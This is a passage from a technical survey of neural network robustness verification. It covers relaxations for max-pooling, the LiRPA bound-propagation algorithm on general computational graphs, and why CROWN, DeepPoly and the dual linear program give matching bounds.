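Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a simpler function in a tool called MaxLin:

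$$U(x)=\frac{u_i-u_j}{u_i-l_i}\,(x_i-l_i)+u_j.$$

It also has the height $(u_i+u_j)/2$ at the midpoint, but it never rises above $u_i$, the highest value that the maximum can take. For the two inputs in the example, all three methods belong to CNN-Cert's family and differ only in $\gamma$:

| Upper function | $\gamma$ | At $(0,1)$ | At $(4,1)$ | At $(0,3)$ | At $(4,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
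| True maximum | – | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ti-Lin: $0.75x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| CNN-Cert: $0.5x_1+0.5x_2+1.5$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| MaxLin: $0.25x_1+3$ | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

All three upper functions equal 3.5 at the midpoint, so they leave the same volume and differ only in where the error lies. With four inputs, as in a $2\times2$ square, CNN-Cert can also leave a larger volume. If all four inputs lie in $[0,1]$, its upper function is $0.25\sum_ix_i+0.75$, which reaches 1.75, while Ti-Lin and MaxLin both give the constant 1.

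Xiao, Ma and colleagues compared the three methods within CNN-Cert's own program, changing only the pooling functions. These are the average $\ell_\infty$ radii for 10 images per network:

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.0120 | 0.0186 | 0.0209 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.0085 | 0.0122 | 0.0167 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

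The running times were similar, so the larger radii required almost no extra computation.

Max-pooling can also be rewritten with ReLUs, since $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this identity to the inputs one at a time and relaxes each ReLU as usual. It bounds each difference by subtracting intervals, which avoids a separate backward pass for every comparison. In the example, $x_1-x_2$ lies in $[-3,3]$, and the upper line gives $x_2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+3)$. This is the same as CNN-Cert's upper function, as is always the case for two inputs. The slope of the lower line can be chosen, so the lower function can be any weighted average of the inputs.

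### Does pooling make a network less robust?

Boopathy and colleagues compared two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional classifier. The certified $\ell_\infty$ radius was 0.0120 with max-pooling and 0.0273 without it. They suggested that such results could help in the search for more robust architectures.

Much of this difference comes from the relaxation. MaxLin certified 0.0209 on the same pooled network, which removes 58% of the difference. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ balls, it removes 37% and 30%. MaxLin's bounds are not exact either, so the relaxation may account for more of the difference than these percentages show.

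Other evidence on the two networks' robustness is mixed. The attack needed a larger average distortion to fool the network with pooling (0.171) than the one without (0.124), which suggests that pooling increased robustness. The CLEVER estimates suggest the opposite, at 0.071 with pooling and 0.126 without. However, the estimate without pooling is larger than the average attack distortion for that network, so CLEVER overestimated the robustness of at least some images. Neither network's certified radius exceeds the other's average attack distortion, so these results do not show which network is more robust.

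### Running these layers on a GPU

CNN-Cert ran on an ordinary processor. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest at multiplying dense matrices, but the coefficients of a convolutional network are mostly zeros. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem with GPUPoly, a verifier that uses a backward pass like CROWN's. For each neuron, GPUPoly finds the earlier neurons that can influence it, called the dependence set. In a convolutional network, this set is the growing window described above. GPUPoly packs the window's coefficients into a small dense matrix, multiplies it by the matching part of the next layer, and repeats this for the wider window. It also stops early when further steps would not improve a result.

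GPUPoly proved the robustness of a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. According to Müller and colleagues, versions built on standard matrix routines ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons.

auto_LiRPA added its own memory-efficient backward pass for convolutions in October 2020 and optimized bounds for max-pooling in July 2021. By September 2022, it could handle the large ImageNet models in that year's verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists convolutional, pooling and residual layers among those that alpha-beta-CROWN supports through this library on GPUs.

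A tool can support a layer and still perform poorly on it. In 2024, Bai and colleagues reported that auto_LiRPA did not work properly on their max-pooling networks. When alpha-beta-CROWN had to split the problem into cases, it needed more than 13 GB of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image, and the researchers counted those images as not verified. In tests by Xiao, Ma and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling, MaxLin was up to 96 times faster than alpha-beta-CROWN and certified more images, although it did no splitting. Both comparisons used software versions from 2024 or earlier.

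## Extending the method to any computational graph

CNN-Cert needed a new derivation for each kind of layer, and researchers had to adapt CROWN separately for recurrent networks and Transformers. Xu and colleagues compare this to working out the gradients of each new network by hand, as researchers did before automatic differentiation. Their LiRPA algorithm needs only one bounding rule per operation and combines the rules automatically for any network structure.

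### Nodes and coefficients

A computational graph breaks a calculation into elementary steps. Input nodes hold values from outside, such as an image or a weight matrix. Every other node holds the result of one operation on the values of earlier nodes, its predecessors. The nodes that use a node's value are its successors. The graph must be acyclic, meaning no path leads from a node back to itself. A recurrent network applies the same layer once for each word or time step, and its graph becomes acyclic when unrolled into one copy of the layer per step.

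Write $X$ for all the inputs together, $h_i(X)$ for the value of node $i$, and $o$ for the output node. The algorithm keeps a row of coefficients $A_i$ for every node and a single constant $d$, such that

$$h_o(X)\ \ge\ \sum_i A_i\,h_i(X)+d\qquad\text{for every } X \text{ in the input set.}$$

At the start, the output node's coefficient is 1 and everything else is zero, so the two sides are equal. Each step then removes one node from the sum by replacing it with a linear bound in terms of its predecessors. When only input nodes remain, the right side is a linear lower bound on the output. An upper bound needs a second set of coefficients with the inequality reversed.

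The earlier recursion for feedforward networks is a special case in which only one layer at a time has nonzero coefficients. In a graph with branches, several nodes can have them at once.

### The backward algorithm

Xu and colleagues process the nodes as follows:

1. Walk back from the output and count, for each node, how many of its successors the output depends on.
2. Put the output node in a queue.
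3. Take a node $i$ from the queue and apply the rule for its operation. The rule supplies coefficients $\Lambda_j$ for the predecessors and a constant $\Delta$ such that $\sum_j\Lambda_jh_j(X)+\Delta\le A_ih_i(X)$.
4. Add each $\Lambda_j$ to $A_j$, add $\Delta$ to $d$, and set $A_i$ to zero.
5. Reduce the count of each predecessor by one. If a count reaches zero and the node is not an input, put that node in the queue.
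6. Repeat from step 3 until the queue is empty.

The count in step 1 leaves out successors that don't lead to the output. The algorithm never visits them, so a count that included them would never reach zero. This matters for intermediate bounds, where the algorithm can start from a hidden node and has to ignore all the layers after it. (IBP or forward mode can also supply these bounds, as described earlier.)

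The rules for a lower bound are short. Here $A$ is the coefficient of the node that the algorithm is processing.

| Operation | Effect of the backward step |
|---|---|
| Linear layer $W\phi+b$ | Adds $AW$ to the coefficient of $\phi$ and $Ab$ to the constant |
| Sum of two nodes | Adds $A$ to the coefficients of both |
| Activation function | Scales $A$ by the slope of the lower line where $A\ge0$ and of the upper line where $A<0$, and adds the intercepts to the constant |
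| Product of two nodes | Uses a plane below the product where $A\ge0$ and one above it where $A<0$ |
| Reshaping or selecting entries | Rearranges the coefficients |

### A graph with a shared input

Consider $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.5x$ for $x\in[-1,1]$. Its graph has an input $x$, two branches $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $s=-0.5x$, and an output $o=r+s$. Since $f(x)=|x|/2$, the true range is $[0,0.5]$.

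Interval arithmetic gives $r\in[0,1]$ and $s\in[-0.5,0.5]$, so the output lies in $[-0.5,1.5]$. The lower end would require $r=0$ and $s=-0.5$, which cannot happen at the same input.

For the backward pass, let $a$ be the lower slope of the ReLU. The coefficients for the lower bound change as follows:

| After processing | $o$ | $r$ | $s$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $o$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
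| $r$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $a$ |
| $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $a-0.5$ |

The constant stays at zero, so $f(x)\ge(a-0.5)\,x$. With $a=0.5$, the coefficients of $x$ from the two branches cancel, and the lower bound is 0. For the upper bound, the ReLU is bounded by the line $0.5x+0.5$. Adding the other branch cancels the $x$ term again and leaves 0.5, so the backward pass gives the exact range.

With $a=0$ or $a=1$, the lower bound is $-0.5$, no better than with intervals. CROWN's adaptive slope is always 0 or 1, so CROWN gets this looser bound. Optimizing the slope with a gradient-based method would move it towards 0.5.

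As with the residual blocks in CNN-Cert, the algorithm has to add the coefficients before concretization. Minimizing $0.5x$ and $-0.5x$ separately would give a total of $-1$, which is worse than the interval bound.

### Why a node waits for its successors

In the graph above, the only shared node is an input, which needs no relaxation. The order of processing matters when a nonlinear node has several successors.

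If we give each neuron in the running example its own node, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ is such a node, because it feeds both $y_1$ and $y_2$. At radius 2, the lower bound after the last activation layer was $-0.875\,y_1+y_2-31.5$. Processing $y_1$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ a coefficient of $-3.5$, and processing $y_2$ adds 2. If the algorithm waits for both before processing $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$, the coefficient is $-1.5$ and the final bound is $-42$.

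Suppose the program instead relaxed each contribution as soon as it arrived. The coefficient $-3.5$ would select the upper line, and the coefficient 2 would select the lower line, which is zero. The final bound would be $-56$, the same as in forward mode. This bound is sound but looser, and the program would have to process the node twice. A program that processed the node only once, before the second contribution arrived, would lose that contribution, and its bound could be wrong.

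### The soundness proof

The proof by Xu and colleagues has two parts. The first shows that if the right side is a lower bound on the output before any step, it still is afterwards. Step 3 replaces the term $A_ih_i(X)$ with an expression that is never larger, and step 4 only collects the new terms.

The second part shows that the algorithm finishes with coefficients on the inputs alone. Because the graph has no cycles, we can number its nodes so that every node has a higher number than its predecessors. The output has the highest number, and the algorithm processes it first. Suppose the algorithm processes every node numbered above $i$ exactly once. These include all successors of node $i$, so the count of node $i$ reaches zero exactly once, and the algorithm then processes it too. By induction, the algorithm processes every non-input node exactly once. After a node is processed, its coefficient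 stays zero, because the algorithm has already processed all of its successors and no later step can add to it.

The first part doesn't depend on the order, so changing the order cannot make the bound invalid as long as the program eventually removes every non-input node.

### Backpropagation and its limits as an analogy

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, also moves from the output to the inputs, applies a local rule at each operation and adds the results where branches meet. According to Li and colleagues, the main difference is that backpropagation passes derivatives through the graph, while LiRPA passes linear bounds.

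LiRPA's local rules need intermediate bounds because they have to hold over a whole set of inputs. The local rules for computing a gradient need only the values from one ordinary evaluation, since a gradient describes the network at a single input.

Backpropagation and LiRPA also differ at branches. Backpropagation multiplies the incoming gradient by a fixed number, so adding two contributions before or after this multiplication gives the same result. In LiRPA, the sign of the total coefficient determines which bounding line applies, which is why the order changed the result from $-42$ to $-56$.

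Two graphs for the same function give the same gradient wherever it exists, but they can give different bounds. The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$ whether the program squares $x$ or multiplies $x$ by itself. For $x\in[-1,1]$, a rule for squares can use the tangent at zero, which gives the exact lower bound of 0. A rule for products doesn't use the fact that the two factors are equal, so the best lower bound it can give is $-1$.

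### Adding a new operation

Supporting a new operation requires a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound that hold over the range of its inputs. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Take the product $xy$ with $x\in[l_x,u_x]$ and $y\in[l_y,u_y]$. Both $x-l_x$ and $y-l_y$ are at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$ gives the first of four bounds, known as the McCormick envelopes. The other three come from the other pairs of ends:

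$$xy\ge l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y,\qquad xy\ge u_yx+u_xy-u_xu_y,$$
$$xy\le l_yx+u_xy-u_xl_y,\qquad xy\le u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y.$$

Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a sound lower plane, and likewise for the upper planes. The program can therefore optimize the averaging weights, as alpha-CROWN optimizes the lower slope of a ReLU.

For $x\in[1,3]$ and $y\in[-1,2]$, the first lower plane is $-x+y+1$. If the product has a coefficient of 2, the backward step adds $-2$ to the coefficient of $x$, 2 to that of $y$, and 2 to the constant. The plane's minimum over the box is $-3$, which is also the product's minimum. The gap between the product and the plane is $(x-1)(y+1)$, which is largest at $(3,2)$, where it equals 6. In general, the largest gap is the width of one factor's range times the width of the other's, so products are hardest to bound when both factors have wide ranges. If one factor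 is constant, the gap is zero because multiplication is then a linear operation.

With this rule, a program can also bound the product of two matrices that both vary, because each entry is a sum of products. It can treat division as multiplication by a reciprocal.

If an operation has no available linear relaxation, an interval bound on its result is a valid substitute. *TorchLean*'s CROWN engine uses such constant bounds for operations that have no specific rule. The analysis remains sound but loses the node's dependence on the input. *TorchLean* also includes a computer-checked proof that IBP is sound on whole graphs.

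An operation can also be a complicated function of several variables. Akinwande and colleagues add such nodes for the motion of physical systems in CLIPPER. They start with a piecewise linear lower bound on the function, defined by its values $L(p)$ at the points $p$ of a grid. For any slopes $a$, they obtain a sound lower plane $a\cdot x+b$ by setting

$$b=\min_p\,\big(L(p)-a\cdot p\big),$$

which pushes the plane down until it lies below the bound at every grid point.

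The alternative is to split the function into elementary operations and relax each one. Splitting made the bounds much looser in earlier examples, such as the activation function Mish, but Akinwande and colleagues found that it tightened them for a unicycle model whose equations multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading. After 50 optimization steps, the box enclosing the reachable states had 3.3 times less volume with the split version, which took 88 seconds instead of 12. Since the state has four coordinates, each one's range shrank by about a quarter on average.

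### Perturbing the weights

In a computational graph, a weight matrix is an input node, just as an image is, so the same algorithm can bound the effect of changing the weights. If the image is fixed, the first layer is linear in its weights and needs no relaxation. In later layers, both the weights and the incoming values vary, so the algorithm uses the relaxation rule for products.

Take the network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ with $x=1$, and let $(w_1,w_2)$ vary within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from $(1,2)$. The ReLU's input stays positive, so the output is $w_1w_2$. With $w_1\in[0.9,1.1]$ and $w_2\in[1.9,2.1]$, the first lower plane is $1.9w_1+0.9w_2-1.71$. Its minimum over the ball is $1.99-0.1\sqrt{1.9^2+0.9^2}\approx1.7798$, just below the true minimum of about 1.7803.

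Xu and colleagues used this to test a hypothesis about training. Some researchers suspect that a network performs better on new data if its training loss is flat, which means that the loss changes little when the weights change. Let $\mathcal L(\theta)$ be the loss for weights $\theta$. LiRPA gives a number $C_U$ such that

$$\mathcal L(\theta+\Delta\theta)\le\mathcal L(\theta)+C_U\qquad\text{whenever }\|\Delta\theta\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

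Ordinary training minimizes $\mathcal L(\theta)$, while their "flat" training minimizes the whole right side.

They trained small three-layer networks on 10% or 1% of the training images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The batch, the group of images used for each update of the weights, ranged from 1% of the selected images to all of them. After training, they calculated a certified limit on how much the loss could rise if the weights of each layer changed by up to 1% of their norm. These are the limits for networks trained on 10% of the images:

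| Data and batch size | Ordinary training | Flat training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% per batch | 2.79 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, all at once | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| FashionMNIST, 1% per batch | 7.89 | 2.49 |
| FashionMNIST, all at once | 9.60 | 1.94 |

Flat training also tended to improve test accuracy, especially with very large batches. Xu and colleagues see this as some evidence for the hypothesis, but they could not rule out side effects of the new training objective as the cause. The limits in the table are upper bounds, so they may have fallen partly because the networks became easier to bound rather than because the loss became flatter.

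### Recurrent networks and Transformers

An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, controls its memory by multiplying the outputs of sigmoid and tanh functions. A Transformer's attention mechanism multiplies vectors that it computes from different words. In both cases the two factors can vary, so both networks need the product rule.

Xu and colleagues applied their algorithm to both in the sentiment test described earlier, where an attacker may replace words with synonyms. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs for networks trained to withstand six replacements.

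| Network | Verified accuracy, trained with IBP | Verified accuracy, trained with IBP+backward |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 76.2% ± 1.7 | 76.6% ± 1.4 |
| Transformer | 76.6% ± 0.3 | 77.4% ± 0.2 |

The gain for the LSTM is smaller than the variation between runs, while the gain for the Transformer is small but clearer. The Transformer was much smaller than a modern language model, with one layer, a hidden size of 64, and inputs of at most 32 tokens. To make the network easier to verify, the researchers also removed the variance terms from its layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer.

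### Neural controllers

Controllers benefit more from the graph algorithm because the property to prove usually combines several functions. Let $\pi$ be the controller, $f(x,\pi(x))$ the next state of the system, and $V$ the energy-like Lyapunov function introduced earlier. Stability requires

$$V(x)-V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)>0$$

for every state $x$ in a region, apart from the resting point itself. Li and colleagues treat the whole expression as one graph, in which $x$ reaches the output along several paths.

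For example, suppose $V(x)=|x|$, the next state is $0.9x$, and $x$ lies in $[1,2]$. When one graph computes the difference $V(x)-V(0.9x)$, the coefficients combine to $x-0.9x=0.1x$, which is at least 0.1, so the property holds. Bounding the two terms separately gives $V(x)\ge1$ and $V(0.9x)\le1.8$, which only guarantees that the difference is at least $-0.8$.

For continuous-time systems, the condition involves the gradient of $V$, so the software adds nodes to the graph that compute this gradient by the chain rule. It bounds these nodes like any others, as in the work on local Lipschitz constants.

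The bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so they can be used to train a controller and its Lyapunov function. The usual alternative is to search for states that violate the Lyapunov condition and train on those. Li and colleagues report that, on a model of a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions, training on the bounds produced a network that was five times faster to verify.

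Akinwande and colleagues follow a system over time by chaining copies of the controller and the equations of motion into one graph, with one copy of each per time step and up to 50 steps in their tests. The backward pass through this graph gives CLIPPER the bounds across time steps described earlier.

### auto_LiRPA and Luna

auto_LiRPA, the library by Xu and colleagues, reads the graph from a model written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and applies the rules automatically. The operations that Li and colleagues list for alpha-beta-CROWN, which uses this library, include division, trigonometric functions, matrix products and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

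Luna, the C++ tool by LeCates and Wu, implements the same algorithm for networks in ONNX, a common file format. It tracks how many successors of each node are still unprocessed and adds the coefficients where branches meet. It passes the constant along only one branch to avoid counting it twice at the next junction. For each new operation, a programmer has to supply an interval rule, a linear relaxation and code that reads the operation from the file.

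In 2026, Luna supported far fewer operations than auto_LiRPA. It supported addition and subtraction but not the product of two variables, and it could handle 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition. LeCates and Wu ran alpha-CROWN with both tools on CPUs for these 11 sets. Luna's output intervals were on average narrower on five sets, equal on four and slightly wider on two. Both tools implement the same method, so these differences come from details the algorithm doesn't specify, such as how to optimize the slopes for intermediate bounds.

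Much of the bookkeeping depends only on the graph, not on the weights or the input set. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) do this part once per architecture and generate a program reusable for other weights and inputs. For DeepPoly, a method closely related to CROWN, their program was on average 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA on GPUs.

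## When CROWN, DeepPoly and dual linear programs give the same bounds

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers in program analysis, optimization and machine learning published methods that look different but do almost the same calculation. For ReLU networks, CROWN and DeepPoly give the same bounds when they use the same lower slopes and intermediate bounds. The dual linear program leads to the same backward pass, with the lower slopes as free variables. Under one condition on the intermediate bounds, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the linear program.

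### DeepPoly as an abstract domain

Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev published DeepPoly in 2019. It is based on abstract interpretation, a technique that analyses a program by running it on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. The abstract domain is the form these descriptions take. An abstract transformer is a rule that computes the description after an operation, and it is sound if that description covers every value the operation can produce.

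DeepPoly describes a neuron $\eta$ by four items, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) writes as $\langle l,u,L,U\rangle$. The items $l$ and $u$ are numbers, $L$ and $U$ are linear expressions in earlier neurons, and

$$l\le\eta\le u,\qquad L\le\eta\le U.$$

Weighted sums and ReLU outputs count as separate neurons. For a weighted sum, $L$ and $U$ are both the sum itself, so this step is exact. For an unstable ReLU, $U$ is the upper line and $L$ is the lower line.

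The older Polyhedra domain allows any number of linear inequalities between variables, which makes it precise but slow to compute. The Octagon domain allows only bounds on sums and differences of two variables. According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), DeepPoly is faster than Polyhedra and, on neural networks, more precise than Octagon.

These are some of the descriptions for the example network at radius 2, with lower slopes of 0 and $h_i$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$:

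| Neuron | $L$ | $U$ | $[l,u]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $2x_1+x_2$ | $2x_1+x_2$ | $[-5,\,7]$ |
| $h_1$ | $0$ | $\tfrac{7}{12}(z_1+5)$ | $[0,\,7]$ |
| $h_2$ | $0$ | $\tfrac{9}{14}(z_2+10)$ | $[0,\,18]$ |
| $y_1$ | $4h_1-2h_2$ | $4h_1-2h_2$ | $[-36,\,28]$ |

DeepPoly finds $l$ and $u$ for a weighted sum by back-substitution. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its $U$ if the coefficient is positive and with its $L$ if the coefficient is negative, then repeats this until only inputs are left:

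$$y_1=4h_1-2h_2\ \le\ 4\cdot\tfrac{7}{12}(z_1+5)-2\cdot0\ =\ \tfrac{14}{3}x_1+\tfrac73x_2+\tfrac{35}{3}\ \le\ 28.$$

Müller and colleagues describe this as a greedy, approximate way to solve the linear program that maximizes $y_1$ subject to all the constraints on earlier neurons.

### Why the numbers agree with CROWN's

The calculation for $y_1$ is the same as in CROWN's backward pass, and the two methods agree in general by induction over the layers. Both compute the first layer's intervals from the same linear functions of the input. If the intervals agree up to some layer, the same slope rule gives the same lines there. Both methods then choose between these lines by the sign of the same accumulated coefficients, so the next layer's intervals also agree.

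*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the bounds from CROWN and DeepPoly as numerically identical. Both methods choose the lower slope by the area criterion. When $u=|l|$, this criterion does not determine the slope, so two implementations can still choose different ones.

Methods with the same slope rule can still give different bounds if their intermediate bounds differ. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes an algorithm that includes IBP, Fast-Lin and CROWN as special cases. At each layer, it keeps the tighter of the IBP bound and the backward bound. On the example network at radius 2, using adaptive slopes throughout, plain CROWN gives a lower bound of $-78$ on the output. With IBP's tighter interval for $y_1$, $[-36,28]$, the same final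 pass gives $-66$. Keeping the tighter bound at the output as well gives IBP's $-56$.

The two methods also differ in ways that the induction does not cover:

- **Input sets.** Descriptions of DeepPoly usually give each input an interval, while CROWN's paper covers $\ell_p$ balls. The intervals are not essential. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) concretizes DeepPoly's expressions over $\ell_p$ balls with Hölder's inequality.
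- **Rounding.** DeepPoly's calculation takes floating-point rounding into account, as Salman and colleagues point out. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to rounding errors. The equality with CROWN is therefore a statement about exact arithmetic.
- **Other activation functions.** For tanh on $[-1,2]$, DeepPoly's upper line passes through the right endpoint with the smaller of the curve's two end slopes, about 0.071. CROWN's upper line passes through the left endpoint with a slope of about 0.816. The recursion is the same, but the bounds are not.

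Fast-Lin has a similar counterpart, DeepZ, an earlier method by the same group as DeepPoly. DeepZ works forward from the input and represents sets as zonotopes. With parallel lines, an unstable ReLU satisfies

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v)=\frac{u}{u-l}\,v+e,\qquad 0\le e\le\frac{u|l|}{u-l}.$$

DeepZ keeps $e$ as a new variable, so its effects on later neurons can still cancel. It then sets $e$ to one end of its range according to the sign of $e$'s total coefficient. Fast-Lin uses the same sign to choose between its two lines. For $y_1$ at radius 2, both methods give $[-38.3,31.5]$. Ordinary forward mode loses these cancellations because it has no variable for $e$.

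### The triangle linear program

Write $v$ for the input of an unstable ReLU and $r$ for its output. The following inequalities hold for every $v\in[l,u]$:

$$r\ge0,\qquad r\ge v,\qquad r\le\frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

When the input to a ReLU ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. CROWN keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single line, so its relaxation covers a larger region.

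*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) combines these triangles into a linear program over the inputs and all the neurons' values. The program minimizes the margin subject to the input range, the equations of the weighted sums, $r=v$ for neurons that are always on, $r=0$ for neurons that are always off, and the three inequalities for each unstable neuron. The network's actual values satisfy all of these constraints, so the minimum is a sound lower bound on the margin. Ehlers (2017) had already used the same triangle in a complete verifier.

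Solving the program directly is slow for large networks. Wong and Kolter instead use its dual, a second optimization problem in which every permitted choice of variables gives a lower bound on the original minimum.

### Dual variables as lower slopes

To derive the dual, suppose that the backward pass has reached an unstable ReLU whose output $r$ has coefficient $g$. Choose three numbers $\mu,\tau,\lambda\ge0$ with $\mu+\tau-\lambda=g$, one for each side of the triangle. Then

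$$g\,r=\mu r+\tau r-\lambda r\ \ge\ \tau v-\lambda\,\frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

If $g\ge0$, we can set $\lambda=0$, $\tau=ag$ and $\mu=(1-a)g$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. The inequality becomes $gr\ge agv$, which is CROWN's step with lower slope $a$. If $g<0$, we set $\mu=\tau=0$ and $\lambda=-g$, which gives CROWN's step with the upper line. So $a$ determines how $g$ is split between the constraints $r\ge v$ and $r\ge0$, and any choice of lower slopes between 0 and 1 gives a feasible point of the dual.

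Theorem 1 of Wong and Kolter writes the dual as a network that runs backward, with $\nu_m=-c$ and

$$\hat\nu_k=W_{k+1}^\top\nu_{k+1},\qquad \nu_k=\frac{u}{u-l}\,[\hat\nu_k]_+-a\,[\hat\nu_k]_-$$

for unstable neurons, adapted here to the layer numbers used earlier. The symbols $[\cdot]_+$ and $[\cdot]_-$ stand for the sizes of the positive and negative parts. For neurons that are always on, $\nu_k=\hat\nu_k$, and for neurons that are always off, $\nu_k=0$. Apart from the sign, $\hat\nu_k$ is the row $g_k$ of the backward pass, and $\nu_k$ is the same row after multiplication by the slopes.

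The bound is a sum of four terms. The last column gives their values for the example network at radius 2 with lower slopes of 0.

| Term in the dual | Counterpart in the backward pass | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $-\sum_k\nu_k^\top b_k$ | Biases | 0 |
| $\sum l\,[\nu]_+$ over unstable neurons | Intercepts of the upper lines | $-35.875$ |
| $-x_0^\top\hat\nu_0$ | Linear part at the centre of the ball | $-0.875$ |
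| $-\epsilon\,\lVert\hat\nu_0\rVert_1$ | Concretization | $-5.25$ |

The total is $-42$, as in the backward pass. For other $\ell_p$ balls, only the norm in the last term changes.

In practice, Wong and Kolter set $a$ to $u/(u-l)$ rather than optimizing it. Weng and colleagues use the same value in Fast-Lin, so the two papers have the same diagonal matrix of slopes. Wong and Kolter also use the dual to compute the intermediate bounds layer by layer, so the two algorithms give the same bounds at every layer.

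Wong and Kolter mainly wanted to train networks, which they did by minimizing the loss calculated from the certified bound. They tested the method on a convolutional digit classifier with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The resulting network misclassified 1.80% of the unaltered test images. An attack raised its error to 4.11%, and the certified maximum error under any such attack was 5.82%. For an ordinarily trained network of the same design, the certified maximum was 100%. Training took about five hours on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

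### The best slopes and the linear program's optimum

With the intermediate bounds fixed at $y_1\in[-36,28]$ and $y_2\in[0,24.29]$, only the lower slope $a$ of $z_2$ affects the lower bound on the example network's output. The backward pass gives

$$f(x)\ \ge\ (-1.75-8.25a)\,x_1+(-0.875+11a)\,x_2-35.875.$$

The minimum over the square is always at $x_1=2$. For $a<7/88$, it is at $x_2=3$ and equals $-42+16.5a$. For larger $a$, the coefficient of $x_2$ is positive, so the minimum is at $x_2=-1$ and equals $-38.5-27.5a$.

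| Lower slope of $z_2$ | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | $-42$ |
| $7/88\approx0.080$ | $-40.6875$ |
| $9/14$ (Fast-Lin's slope) | $-56.18$ |
| 1 (adaptive slope) | $-66$ |

The best bound, $-40.6875$, is also the minimum of the linear program. To show this, it is enough to find values that satisfy the program's constraints and give the same result. At $x=(2,1.5)$ we have $z_1=5.5$ and $z_2=0$. The triangles allow $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ to be replaced by 6.125 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ by 0, which makes $y_1=24.5$ and $y_2=12.25$. They also allow $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$ to be replaced by 26.46875, and

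$$-2\cdot26.46875+12.25=-40.6875.$$

No point that satisfies the constraints can lie below a dual bound, so both values are optimal.

The general proof requires each interval $[l,u]$ to contain every value that the linear program's constraints on earlier layers allow. Intermediate bounds from IBP or from backward passes through the same relaxations meet this requirement, because they are never tighter than the linear program's own bounds.

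In the last hidden layer, for given inputs $v$, the program sets each unstable neuron's output to the upper line if that output's coefficient is negative and to $\max(0,v)$ if it is positive. Since $\max(0,v)$ is the largest value of $av$ for $a$ between 0 and 1, the program's optimum is a minimum over $v$ of a maximum over the slopes $a$. The expression is linear in the slopes and in $v$ when the other is fixed, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem we can swap the minimum and maximum and choose the slopes first. This leaves a linear program with one layer fewer, and repeating the step leads back to the input.

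### When the linear program is tighter

The condition can fail if the intermediate bounds come from a stronger method. Suppose an exact solver finds that the range of $y_1$ is $[-36,22]$. The best slopes then give an output bound of about $-33.65$, while the linear program gives $-33$, the true minimum.

The difference comes from the triangle for $y_1$. Its sides meet at $y_1=22$, so the linear program excludes larger values. The backward pass allows them, and its bound is lowest at a point where the relaxed value of $y_1$ is 24.5. Theorem 1 of Wong and Kolter states the equality without this condition. Their proof assumes that an upper and a lower side of the triangle cannot both hold with equality, but they do at $v=l$ and $v=u$. This does not affect their algorithm, because its intermediate bounds meet the condition.

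A different upper line removes the gap in this example. The line $\tfrac14y_1+16.5$ is sound on $[-36,22]$, and it gives

$$f\ \ge\ -2\left(\tfrac14y_1+16.5\right)+y_2\ =\ 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)-33\ \ge\ -33.$$

This line lies above the usual upper line everywhere in the interval except at 22, yet it gives a better bound on the output. The earlier argument that the lowest upper line is always best can therefore fail when the intermediate bounds are tighter than the relaxation itself could prove.

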